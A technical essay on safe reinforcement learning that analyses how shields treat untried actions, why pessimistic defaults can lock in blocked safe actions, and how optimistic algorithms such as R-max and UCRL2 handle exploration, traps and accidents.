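# Shields that treat untried actions as unsafe, and whether they ever become permissive

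## How a shield decides, and what it must assume about actions nobody has tried

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which is a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In some settings, such as a robot working among people, a single error can do unacceptable harm. A shield is a component between the agent and its environment that removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices, both during and after training. The agent still learns by trial and error among the remaining actions.

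To separate safe actions from unsafe ones, a shield needs a model of what each action does. Most work on shielding takes that model as given, and Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, still list it as the one requirement that their software leaves to the user. If nobody has a model, it must come from the agent's own experience, which covers only the actions the agent has tried. A cautious designer will want the shield to block all other actions, but then the agent never tries them, even if they are harmless. Whether such a shield ever becomes more permissive depends on a few details of its construction.

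### The model and the rule

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a start state and a set of actions. Each state-action pair has a probability distribution over next states, which forms one row of the model. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies assign one action to each state, while others randomise or take the history into account.

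A safety specification defines a set of unsafe states that the agent must never enter. Researchers write it in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, as "always not unsafe". If a rule of this kind, such as "the tank never runs dry", is broken, the violation shows up after finitely many steps. "Somebody eventually refills the tank" is not a safety rule, because the refill may still come however long one has waited. Rules that depend on past events, such as "an open valve stays open for three seconds", can be put in the same form. A small automaton tracks how long the valve has been open, and the designer adds its state to the model's state, so the rule again becomes a set of states to avoid.

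### Solving the safety game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) worked out the basic construction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, using a hot water tank as their example. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. This description gives the range of what may happen but no probabilities. Such a coarse model is called an abstraction.

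Combining the abstraction with the specification gives a game of 602 states between the agent and its environment. In each round the environment may produce any outcome that the abstraction permits, and the agent loses if the game reaches an unsafe state. An algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the unsafe states. It removes them, then removes every state in which every available action could lead to a removed state, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows an action if and only if all of its possible outcomes are in that region.

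For the tank, the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is still safe, but once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. For the second proof, they show that for every blocked action there is some MDP, consistent with the abstraction, in which taking the action creates a positive probability of a violation whatever the agent does next. That MDP need not be the real environment. The abstraction has to be conservative, meaning that it covers everything the real environment can do, or the safety guarantee no longer holds. It may also cover much that the real environment can't do, in which case the shield blocks actions that are harmless in reality and still counts as minimally interfering.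 "As permissive as possible" is therefore always relative to a model, and a shield built from an imprecise model can be much more restrictive than the true-model shield, the one that a designer could compute from the real transition probabilities.

### Why certain safety gives one best shield

As long as safety must hold with certainty, any two safe shields can be merged into one safe shield. Suppose the first works on a set of states W₁ that contains no unsafe state, and allows only actions that cannot lead out of W₁. The second does the same on a set W₂. In every state of either set, the merged shield allows any action that either shield allows there. Each such action leads to a state in W₁ or W₂, where at least one of the two shields allows a further action. The agent therefore never leaves the combined set, which contains no unsafe state.

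Merging all safe shields in this way yields a single largest one, the maximally permissive shield, and it is the shield that the safety game produces. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, state the result as a theorem for a tolerated risk of zero: one shield makes every policy safe and leaves every policy that was already safe untouched. (The merging argument breaks down once the specification tolerates some risk, which a later section takes up.)

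The argument depends only on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are. The transition graph records these possible next states. The designer needs to know only this graph to guarantee safety.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A classical shield allows only actions that are certain to be safe, and often no action is. If every movement on a slippery floor carries a tiny chance of a fall, the shield blocks them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compared actions by risk, the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state after taking the action. Their shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set factor.

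An absolute threshold has since become common. In the version of Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the designer picks a horizon of h steps and a tolerated risk θ. The score of an action is the best achievable probability of staying safe over that horizon after taking it:

P_h(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · P_{h−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′,

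where P_{h−1}(s′) is the probability of staying safe from s′ under the safest possible policy. The shield allows the action if its score is at least 1 − θ. Take an action that leads with probability 0.9 to a state with score 0.99, and with probability 0.1 to a state with score 0.5. Its own score is 0.891 + 0.05 = 0.941. A shield with θ = 0.1 allows it and a shield with θ = 0.05 blocks it.

Sometimes no action in a state meets the threshold. Since the agent must do something, the shield then allows the safest action and any others whose scores are within a small margin of it. The shield applies the threshold separately in each state, regardless of risks already taken. An agent that takes ten actions in a row, each with a 4% chance of an accident, stays within a 5% threshold at every step, yet it has an accident in about a third of such runs. Brorholt and colleagues accept this accumulated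 risk to keep the computation manageable.

### From counts to probabilities

A probabilistic shield needs a model with transition probabilities, and an agent that isn't given a model can estimate them by counting. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of those times that led to state s′. The simplest estimate of the probability T(s, a, s′) is N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a). If one of twenty tries led to an accident, the estimated risk is 5%.

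If an action has been tried five times without an accident, its estimated risk is zero, which is plainly too confident. In experiments on three small environments, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) found that shields built on such point estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. The remedy is to put a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. An MDP with these bounds is called an interval MDP.

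*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses a standard interval based on Hoeffding's inequality. The interval extends √(ln(2/δ) / 2N(s, a)) on each side of the estimate, where δ is the accepted probability that it misses the true value. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed from the exact binomial distribution and is much tighter for rare events. For an action that can either cause an accident or do no harm, and has not yet caused an accident, bringing the upper bound on the accident's probability below 5% with δ at 1% takes 1,060 tries with Hoeffding's interval and 104 with Clopper–Pearson.

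When an action's risk is known only as an interval, a shield can use either the worst case or the best case. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30%, in an application that tolerates 20%. A robust shield blocks the action because the risk could be as high as 30%, while an optimistic shield allows it because the risk could be as low as 10%.

### The row with nothing in it

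For a state-action pair that the agent has never tried, N(s, a) is zero and the fraction becomes 0/0. Galesloot and colleagues handle this case explicitly in the point estimate they use for planning, by setting every entry of the row to zero. The row then adds up to 0 instead of 1, so it is not a probability distribution. Their shield uses intervals instead of this point estimate.

If the row is left as zeros, the verdict depends on whether the tool computes safety or risk. In the formula above, the zeros sum to a safety score of 0, so the shield blocks the action. Many tools instead compute risk with a sum of the same shape, so the zeros give a risk of 0 and the shield allows the action. The definitions of Pranger and Könighofer avoid this problem only because they don't count an action as available if it has no possible next state. The designer therefore has to fill in the row deliberately,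 and there are four usual ways to do so.

| How the designer completes the row | Score of the untried action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A certain transition to an unsafe state with no way out (an unsafe sink) | 0 | Block |
| A self-loop: the action leaves the agent where it is | 1 in any safe state | Allow |
| Outright permission: the pair skips the calculation | None | Allow |
| An interval from almost 0 to 1 for each possible next state | Worst case: near 0 if one of them is unsafe. Best case: near 1 if one of them is safe for good | Worst case: block. Best case: allow |

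The self-loop and outright permission look alike in the last column, but they affect the rest of the model differently. Under "always not unsafe", an agent that could stay in a safe state for ever by repeating one action would be perfectly safe there. An imagined self-loop therefore raises the score of the whole state to 1, and with it the scores of actions that lead to that state, although the refuge may not exist. Outright permission concerns only the one pair. (If the specification also requires the agent to reach a target, a loop that never arrives earns no credit. The untried action then scores the same as the best alternative in that state.)

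The unsafe sink spreads in the same way, but it lowers scores instead of raising them. A state in which the agent has tried nothing scores 0. An action that reliably leads there also scores 0, even if the agent has taken it a thousand times without harm. A shield with this completion can therefore block familiar actions that lead to unexplored states, as well as the untried actions themselves. The fallback softens this a little, because if the agent does reach a state where every action is untried, all of them tie at 0 and the fallback allows them all.

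When a shield uses intervals, which untried actions it can allow depends largely on what the designer knows about the transition graph. If the graph shows that every possible outcome of an untried action is permanently safe, the shield can allow the action without any samples, because even the worst case is harmless. Without a graph, the worst case includes a jump to any state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of tries can rule out such a jump, unless one also assumes that every real transition has at least some minimum probability.

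Another way to fill the row is to start the counts above zero. Brorholt and colleagues describe an estimate that does this with a weight w, which stands in for earlier observations of each possible next state. For the action with one harmless outcome and one accident, w = 10 gives an estimated risk of 9/18, or one half, before any data arrive. At a tolerated risk of 5%, the shield blocks the action, and it would take 162 accident-free tries to change that. The formula therefore treats the untried action as unsafe in practice, even though it weights both outcomes equally.

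A pessimistic default counts an untried pair as unsafe until data show otherwise, and an optimistic default counts it as safe. Brorholt and colleagues point out that a shield with a pessimistic default cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one whose estimate is still too coarse to judge, so it blocks both. Blocking the risky action is intended, but blocking the other also prevents the trial that would show whether it is safe. The first evidence must then come from the fallback, from random exploration outside the shield, from data that another policy collected, or from somebody who already knows what the action does.

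## A small example in which a safe action stays blocked for ever

Suppose an agent has none of these sources of evidence and its shield has a pessimistic default. Two actions are then enough to produce lock-in, where a safe action stays blocked for lack of data.

### Two actions and a tolerated risk of 5%

Each episode starts in the same state, where the agent chooses once between actions a and b. Action a is harmless and earns a reward of 1, and the agent has taken it 2,000 times without an accident. Nobody has tried action b. Its true probability of dropping the agent into a pit is 0.02. Falling into the pit earns nothing, and otherwise b earns a reward of 10. The pit is the only unsafe state, and the tolerated risk θ is 0.05.

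A designer who knew these probabilities would give b a safety score of 0.98. The threshold is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the true-model shield allows both actions. Since b earns 9.8 on average and a earns 1, the agent would soon settle on b. It would fall into the pit in about one episode in fifty, which the specification permits.

The learned shield has only the counts, and it treats the pit as a possible outcome of either action. It computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each action's risk, with an error probability of 1%, and uses the upper end as the worst-case risk. Under the formula that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, the interval for an action with no trials runs from 0 to 1, so the worst-case risk of b is 100%.

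| Episodes so far | Trials of a | Worst-case risk of a | Trials of b | Worst-case risk of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.26% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.18% | 0 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 12,000 | 0.044% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,002,000 | 0.0005% | 0 | 100% |

Each update improves the estimate for a, which the shield allowed from the beginning, and leaves the estimate for b unchanged. The agent forgoes 8.8 units of expected reward in every episode, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A better learning algorithm makes no difference. Some algorithms add a bonus for novelty, which may lead the agent to rank b first in every episode, but the shield still blocks it.

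### Why the set of tried pairs never grows

The same thing happens in an MDP with any number of states and actions. Take the state-action pairs that have at least one trial at the start, and call them the initial coverage. A shield with a pessimistic default never gets beyond its initial coverage if three conditions hold:

1. There are no other data. New trials come only from actions that the agent takes under the shield.
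2. There is no generalisation. Only trials of a pair itself count as evidence about that pair.
3. There is no exception for states in which every action looks unsafe. The shield blocks all of them, the agent stops, and the episode ends.

The proof is by induction on the agent's steps. Before the first step, the tried pairs are exactly the initial coverage. Suppose this still holds before some later step, when the agent is in state s. The shield could allow an untried action in s only because of data about other pairs, which condition 2 excludes, or through an exception, which condition 3 excludes. The agent therefore takes an action that has already been tried in s. This adds a trial to a pair in the initial coverage, and by condition 1 no other data arrive. The step therefore leaves the set of tried pairs unchanged, and by induction the set stays the same for ever.

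This argument holds no matter how the shield turns counts into risks, how often it updates or how the agent learns, so longer training and tighter intervals can't fix lock-in. Fixing it requires giving up the pessimistic default or one of the three conditions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, for instance, give up the first condition by sampling every pair in a simulator before the agent starts, so their initial coverage is complete.

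The fallback in the shield of Brorholt and colleagues drops condition 3. It doesn't unblock b, because it applies only if no action meets the threshold, and a already does. In their experiments, an agent confined to its shield likewise stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route.

### The best that such a shield can become

The shield can still improve within its initial coverage, and the exact limit is the true-model shield of a smaller MDP. This MDP keeps the real MDP's true probabilities but only the state-action pairs in the initial coverage. States left with no actions count as unsafe, as they do when a shield completes untried rows with an unsafe sink.

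The learned shield can't become more permissive than this if all its intervals contain the true probabilities. In that case, the true probabilities are among the candidates from which the shield picks the worst case. An action's worst-case score therefore can't be higher than its true score in the smaller MDP, so if the true score is below the threshold, the worst-case score is too.

Now suppose that the agent keeps trying every pair in the initial coverage. The intervals shrink towards the true probabilities, and over a fixed horizon of h steps the scores converge to the true scores of the smaller MDP. After enough trials, the shield allows every action whose true score there lies above the threshold. (An action exactly on the threshold may stay blocked, because its worst-case score approaches the threshold from below.)

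Convergence is harder if safety has to hold over an unlimited horizon. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a coin. The probability that repeated tosses eventually show heads is 1 if heads has any chance, and 0 otherwise. A run of tails, however long, can't show which is true. Knowing the transition graph or a minimum transition probability again solves the problem.

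In the example, the smaller MDP contains only action a. The shield allows a before the first episode and never becomes more permissive. In a larger model, well-tested actions that always lead to unexplored states also stay blocked, however many more times they are tried. Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed data set, is similarly limited because its guarantees apply only to behaviour that the data cover.

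### An action blocked by bad luck

Even this limit may never be reached, because reaching it requires the agent to keep trying every pair in the initial coverage. The shield can also block a pair that the agent has already tried, and the count for that pair then stops increasing.

Suppose the designer allows ten trials of b before turning on the shield, and the shield uses the point estimate of risk, accidents divided by trials. The chance of at least one accident in ten trials is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If one occurs, the estimated risk is at least 10%, and the shield blocks b. The estimate then never changes because b is never tried again.

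In the other 82% of cases the estimate is zero, and the agent goes on using b. But if the shield recomputes the estimate after every trial, a first accident by the nineteenth trial still gets b blocked, since 1/19 is more than 5%. The chance of at least one accident in the first 19 trials is 32%. A cluster of accidents can also get b blocked later, for example two within the first 39 trials.

The total chance that the shield blocks b for good can be calculated exactly. The estimate stays within 5% as long as 20 times the number of accidents never exceeds the number of trials. The chance of this is (1 − 20 × 0.02) / 0.98, or about 61%, by the ballot theorem, a classical result about random walks. In the remaining 39% of runs, the shield eventually blocks b for good, although b's true risk of 2% is less than half the tolerated 5%.

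Errors in the opposite direction correct themselves, because the agent keeps collecting data on an action that looks safer than it is, whereas it collects none on a blocked action. An action with a true risk of 20% has an 11% chance of causing no accident in ten free trials. The shield then allows it, the agent keeps using it, and the first accident comes after five more trials on average. That accident, or one of the next few, pushes the estimate above 5%.

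Organisation theorists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that any process that repeats what has worked is biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel alternatives such as b. People and firms can therefore come to look risk-averse without preferring caution. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. The summary also says the bias weakens when friends or bosses draw people into activities they would have avoided, which, in terms of the proof, gives those people other data.

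A milder shield might make b rare without banning it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias persists in this case. In his example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The final average is −0.14 in expectation, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. A bad start affects the final average more because fewer later payoffs dilute it. Bayesian learners, who take the sample size into account, are right on average, but most of them still end up too pessimistic. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so even rare trials of b would reduce it, but a complete block makes the error permanent.

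More free trials at the start also help, though sometimes slowly. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied people who choose in turn between two products with unknown success rates. Everyone sees an equal number of initial samples of each product, plus all later results, and picks the product with the better record. With some probability, nobody ever picks the better product again. If the two products are close in quality, this probability shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of initial samples, so four times as many samples can at best halve the guaranteed chance of failure. The same bound holds if people mark down products with few samples, however strongly they do so. The result doesn't carry over directly to shields, because a shield compares risks with a fixed threshold instead of with each other, but it suggests that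 free trials are least effective for actions whose true risk is close to the tolerated one.

Waiting longer works well for b, which is not so close. If the shield first classifies b after 100 trials instead of ten, the chance that it wrongly blocks b at that point falls from 18% to about 1.5%. Denrell and March describe this kind of protection, in which slower adaptation reduces the bias. They also point out the drawback that one persists longer with alternatives that really are bad. In 100 trials, b causes two accidents on average, and an action with a true risk of 20% causes twenty.

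### How many trials would unblock b

Those figures are for a shield that uses point estimates, and a robust shield needs far more evidence before it allows b. Even after ten trials of b without an accident, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its risk is 41%, so the robust shield blocks b after the ten free trials whatever their outcome.

The bound is easy to derive when there have been no accidents. An error probability of 1% leaves 0.5% for each side of the interval. The upper bound is the risk p at which N accident-free trials would have a probability of just 0.5%:

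(1 − p)^N = 0.005, and therefore p = 1 − 0.005^(1/N).

Setting p to 5% gives the 104 trials from the previous section, against 1,060 with Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality requires more trials because it applies to any bounded quantity, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is specific to yes-or-no outcomes, as Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) explain in *What Are the Odds?*

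But b has a 2% chance of an accident on each trial, so the chance of 104 trials without one is 0.98¹⁰⁴, or about 12%. For 1,060 trials, the chance is about one in two billion. In practice, the shield has to unblock b despite some accidents, and each accident raises the number of trials required.

| Accidents so far | Trials needed with Clopper–Pearson | Trials needed with Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
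| 0 | 104 | 1,060 |
| 1 | 146 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 182 | 1,139 |
| 6 | 309 | 1,289 |

If the true risk is 2% and accidents come at their average rate, the agent needs about 309 trials, including about six falls into the pit, before a Clopper–Pearson shield accepts b. With Hoeffding's inequality, it needs 2,944 trials and about 59 falls, nearly ten times as many of each.

These counts apply when b is the only uncertain action. In a larger model, the designer usually wants all intervals to be correct at once. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard method, which divides the permitted error evenly among all transitions. With 1,000 transitions and a total error of 1%, the requirement for b rises to 238 accident-free trials with Clopper–Pearson and 2,442 with Hoeffding. The increase is modest because the required number grows only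 logarithmically as the permitted error for each transition shrinks, here by a factor of 1,000. Even so, the chance of 238 trials of b without an accident is below 1%.

The counts in the table are valid only for a shield that checks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. A shield that updates as it goes checks repeatedly, and each update gives an action whose true risk is just above 5% another chance to look safe. A procedure that may stop sampling whenever the data look right can end up with an interval that misses the true value, even though each interval would have been sound at a fixed sample size. Kueffner and colleagues show that ignoring this problem is a common error in published methods for learned MDPs and invalidates their proofs.

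One crude fix is to give each check a smaller share of the permitted error than the last. If the share halves every time, b needs 239 accident-free trials to pass at the tenth update. Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences instead. These are series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however often one checks. Their software needed on average a fiftieth as many samples as earlier tools. Part of the reduction comes from how it chooses what to sample, and it samples unsafe states freely, which an agent outside a simulator can't do.

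## R-max and UCRL2, which assume the best about untried actions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use an optimistic default, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty, which is the opposite of the rule that causes lock-in. The agent assigns each action the highest value its data allow and picks the action with the highest estimate, so an untried action looks attractive. R-max and UCRL2 are two standard examples. Neither has a shield or a safety specification. Both maximise reward, so an accident matters only to the extent that it reduces reward.

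### How R-max works

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, proved that optimism, until then a useful trick without a theory behind it, leads to near-optimal reward in polynomial time. They state the algorithm for games between two players, and an MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one move. The user supplies R_max, the highest reward possible in one step, and T, the number of steps over which the agent plans. The agent then proceeds as follows:

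1. It adds an imaginary state to its model, where every action earns R_max and leads back to the same state. It enters every real state-action pair as earning R_max and leading to the imaginary state with certainty.
2. It computes the policy that earns the most over the next T steps in this model, and follows it.
3. It records where each action leads. When a pair has had m trials, the agent declares the pair known, replaces the imaginary entries with the observed averages and plans again.

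The imaginary state is the opposite of the unsafe sink, but its effect spreads in the same way. An action that reliably leads to an unexplored state takes on that state's high value, so the agent will cross many familiar states to reach an unexplored one.

The proof rests on one observation. Let p be the probability that the agent tries an unknown pair during the next T steps, and suppose for simplicity that the entries for known pairs are exact. Measured as average reward per step,

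real reward ≥ reward in the model − p · R_max ≥ best possible real reward − p · R_max.

The first inequality holds because the model and reality differ only at unknown pairs. The second holds because values in the model are never too low, so its best policy appears at least as good as the best policy in reality. If R_max is 10 and p is below 5%, the agent earns within 0.5 of the best possible reward. If p is 5% or more, the agent has at least a 5% chance of learning something new. It doesn't need to know which case it is in. With S states and A actions, it can try unknown pairs at most S · A · m times before it knows them all.

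The guarantee requires a very large m. The main term in Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula is (4 · S · T · R_max / ε)³, where ε is the tolerated shortfall in reward. For 10 states, a T of 10 steps and a shortfall of a tenth of R_max, this comes to 64 billion trials of every pair. In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) treat m as an input, so a user willing to give up the guarantee can set it much lower.

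### How UCRL2 works

R-max switches from imagination to data all at once, at the m-th trial. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, makes the change gradually. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and divides time into episodes, which have nothing to do with restarts. At the start of each episode it forms the set of all MDPs that are compatible with the data. For a pair with N trials at step t, an MDP belongs to this set if

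- its mean reward is within √(7 ln(2SAt/δ) / 2N) of the observed average, and
- its row of transition probabilities differs from the observed frequencies by at most √(14 S ln(2At/δ) / N), adding up the differences over all next states.

Here δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. For an untried pair, the formulas use N = 1 and the observed row is all zeros. Such a row would cause problems in a shield, but it is harmless here because the permitted difference is more than 3. Every probability distribution differs from a row of zeros by exactly 1, so the set contains them all. The algorithm may assume that the untried action earns the full reward and leads straight to the best state.

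UCRL2 then searches this set for the MDP and policy with the highest average reward. For each pair, it moves as much probability as the limit permits from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. If the estimated probabilities are 0.9 for a good state and 0.1 for a bad one, and the total permitted difference is 0.1, UCRL2 plans with 0.95 and 0.05. A robust shield shifts probability in the other direction. The agent follows the resulting policy until its trials of some pair have doubled, and then a new episode begins.

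Jaksch and colleagues measure the result by regret, which is the reward that the best policy would have collected on average over T steps minus the reward that the agent did collect. T here is the total running time. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

D is the diameter of the MDP. For each pair of states, the fastest policy gets from the first to the second in some expected number of steps, and D is the largest of these numbers over all pairs.

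The regret bound depends on the diameter D because D limits how much reward the agent can lose through an error in its model. From any state, the agent can reach the most valuable state in at most D steps on average, and it misses at most one unit of reward per step on the way. No two states therefore differ in value by more than D, so a small error in a transition probability reduces reward by at most that error times D. The errors shrink with more trials, and summing them over all visits gives the square root in the bound. Some dependence on D is unavoidable, since Jaksch and colleagues also show that for every algorithm there is an MDP in which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(D · S · A · T).

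Because the bound grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step goes to zero. The locked-in shield from the last section, by contrast, keeps losing 8.8 units in every episode.

### Why optimism corrects its errors

As the last section showed, an error corrects itself only if it makes an action look better than it is. An optimistic default errs only by overestimating untried actions, while a pessimistic default errs only by underestimating them.

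In the example with actions a and b, R-max takes b in the first episode because it values the familiar action a at 1 and the untried b at 10, the highest reward available. After m trials, its estimate for b is near the true 9.8, still far above 1, so it keeps taking b. R-max does not get locked into a, and no one has to supply a first sample of b from outside.

Bad luck can still mislead R-max. It uses only the first m samples of a pair and then freezes the estimate. If those samples are much worse than average, the agent may drop a good action and never return to it, just as a shield does after an unlucky run. The guarantee allows for this by holding only with probability 1 − δ. In the example, the danger is negligible even with m = 10, because R-max would prefer a to b only if all ten trials of b ended in the pit, which has a probability of about one in 10¹⁷. R-max compares the average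 rewards of a and b, which are far apart, whereas the shield compares b's risk of 2% with a nearby threshold of 5%.

UCRL2 also closes this gap. The step count t appears inside the logarithm in the formula for its intervals, so an action's interval slowly widens again while the agent isn't trying it. Eventually the interval's upper end exceeds the value of the action the agent currently prefers, and the agent tries the neglected action again.

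### What the first trials cost

R-max has about 0.02m accidents on b before it marks the pair as known, or about two when m = 100. These accidents are acceptable by the designer's own standard, because the true-model shield allows b and would permit accidents at the same rate.

The trouble is that R-max tests every other action in the same way. Add an action c that always drops the agent into the pit. Untried, c counts as worth 10, slightly more than b's estimated 9.8, so the agent takes it m times and has m accidents. With m = 100, the ninety-nine falls already on record have no influence on the decision to try c once more. (The original version updates a pair's reward after the first trial, but the pair goes on leading to the imaginary state until trial m.)

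UCRL2 uses its data from the start, but it also needs many accidents. Suppose the example is a single state with three actions, rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and δ is 1%. At the millionth step, the optimistic value of c is below that of b only if the agent has already taken c about 72 times. At the trillionth step, the threshold is about 124 times. The agent eventually takes c very rarely but never stops, because the mechanism that makes it retry good actions after unlucky results also makes it retry bad ones.

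A penalty for accidents does not help R-max, since the agent ignores it until trial m. If the designer sets m by the original formula, the penalty makes things worse. Suppose each fall carries a penalty of 90. Rewards then run from −90 to 10, a range of 100 instead of 10. The formula contains the cube of this range, so it requires a thousand times as many trials of every action, including c.

Optimism also doesn't make the final policy safe. If an action earned 15 four times out of five and otherwise ended in the pit, its average reward would be 12. R-max would settle on it and fall in one episode out of five, four times as often as the specification tolerates. An optimistic learner needs a separate limit on harm, and a later section covers methods that are optimistic about reward and pessimistic about harm.

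Prior knowledge can reduce the number of harmful trials, but only for dangers that somebody has already identified. Strehl and colleagues let the designer replace the maximal value of an untried pair with any upper bound on its true value. Their bound on R-max's mistakes then counts only the pairs whose starting value is at least the best achievable value in that state minus ε. If the designer knows that c is always fatal and enters 0 for it, the agent never takes c. But if someone enters 0 for b out of caution, the entry is below b's true value, and b again goes untried.

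### What a finite diameter rules out

So far, every fall has ended the episode and the agent has started again. If the agent is not reset, it stays in the pit after its first fall on c, and the expected time from the pit to any other state is infinite. The diameter is then infinite too, so UCRL2's regret bound guarantees nothing. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for useful regret bounds, because exploration may take the learner into a bad part of the MDP, from which it needs up to D steps to return.

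No algorithm can avoid the assumption, as a pair of MDPs shows. In both, the agent first chooses between two doors. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a room that gives no reward and has no exit. The two MDPs differ only in which door is which. The agent can't tell them apart before it chooses, so in at least one of them it picks the wrong door with probability at least one half. Its expected regret in that MDP is at least T/2 after T steps, so it grows linearly with time. Brafman and Tennenholtz make the same point about a state with one good action, which no learner without prior knowledge can be expected to guess.

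If a third door is already known to lead to a room with a reward of 0.5, a pessimistic agent takes it and is certain to forgo half the possible reward. R-max and UCRL2 end up trying an unknown door instead, because they assign it a reward of 1. The optimistic default therefore does the most harm where a safe alternative exists.

A finite diameter rules out only harm that stops the agent from reaching some states again. If a robot injures someone and an engineer then restarts it, the robot can still reach every state in its model. The diameter is finite and the regret bound holds, with the injury counted as a few steps of lost reward. Episodes in the original example also always restart, so UCRL2's guarantee applies however often the agent falls.

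### Measures that stop counting after a trap

Other guarantees for optimistic algorithms do not require a finite diameter. They cover MDPs with traps because of what they compare the agent with.

Strehl and colleagues use a measure that Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. The sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of steps t at which its expected future reward from the current state is more than ε below the best achievable from that same state:

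V^agent(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε.

An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in MDPs") if, with high probability, this number stays below a polynomial in the size of the problem. For R-max, Strehl and colleagues prove a bound of order S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ < 1 multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay.

Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that an agent can earn 1 per step outside a trap and nothing inside. The best value outside is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that walks into the trap on its first step makes one mistake, which loses 100 in value. After that, the best achievable value is 0, which the agent achieves, so its count of mistakes stays at 1. An agent that spends 500 steps testing harmless but inferior actions can make up to 500 mistakes, although it is far better off. Strehl and colleagues state that their definition limits only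 the number of bad steps, not how bad each one may be.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent whose first action takes it into one of two disconnected regions, one rich and one poor. Comparing the agent with the best policy from the start would penalise it for a wrong first choice, although it had to choose blindly. One solution is to let the agent restart from a fixed state, as in the example of a and b. Without restarts, the natural alternative is to judge the agent from its current state.

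The original R-max guarantee has the same leniency in another form. Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value as its average reward from the worst starting state. If the MDP has a trap, the worst starting state is inside it, so the target falls to what the agent can earn there. They say their results are mainly of interest when every state can be reached from every other.

These proofs are correct, but "near-optimal with high probability" does not mean safe. UCRL2's theorem assumes that traps don't exist, and the theorems for R-max don't count the reward the agent loses after it enters one.

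### What guaranteed optimality implies where traps exist

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that, under broad conditions, no other way of exploring can find the best behaviour and still avoid destruction. The paper considers agents without restarts in any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Such an environment need not be an MDP, since it may depend on the whole history and change its behaviour at any time.

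An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best achievable value goes to zero with probability 1. Both values are again measured from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap meets this requirement trivially. The requirement is therefore much weaker than low regret. The theorem also needs Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven Assumption, that the true environment offers no way to earn close to the maximal reward forever.

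Under these assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if recognisable opportunities keep recurring in which some fixed course of action would bring it about with at least a certain minimum probability. The agent therefore either gets destroyed or eventually stops having such opportunities to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world that couldn't even destroy itself would have lost most of its powers.

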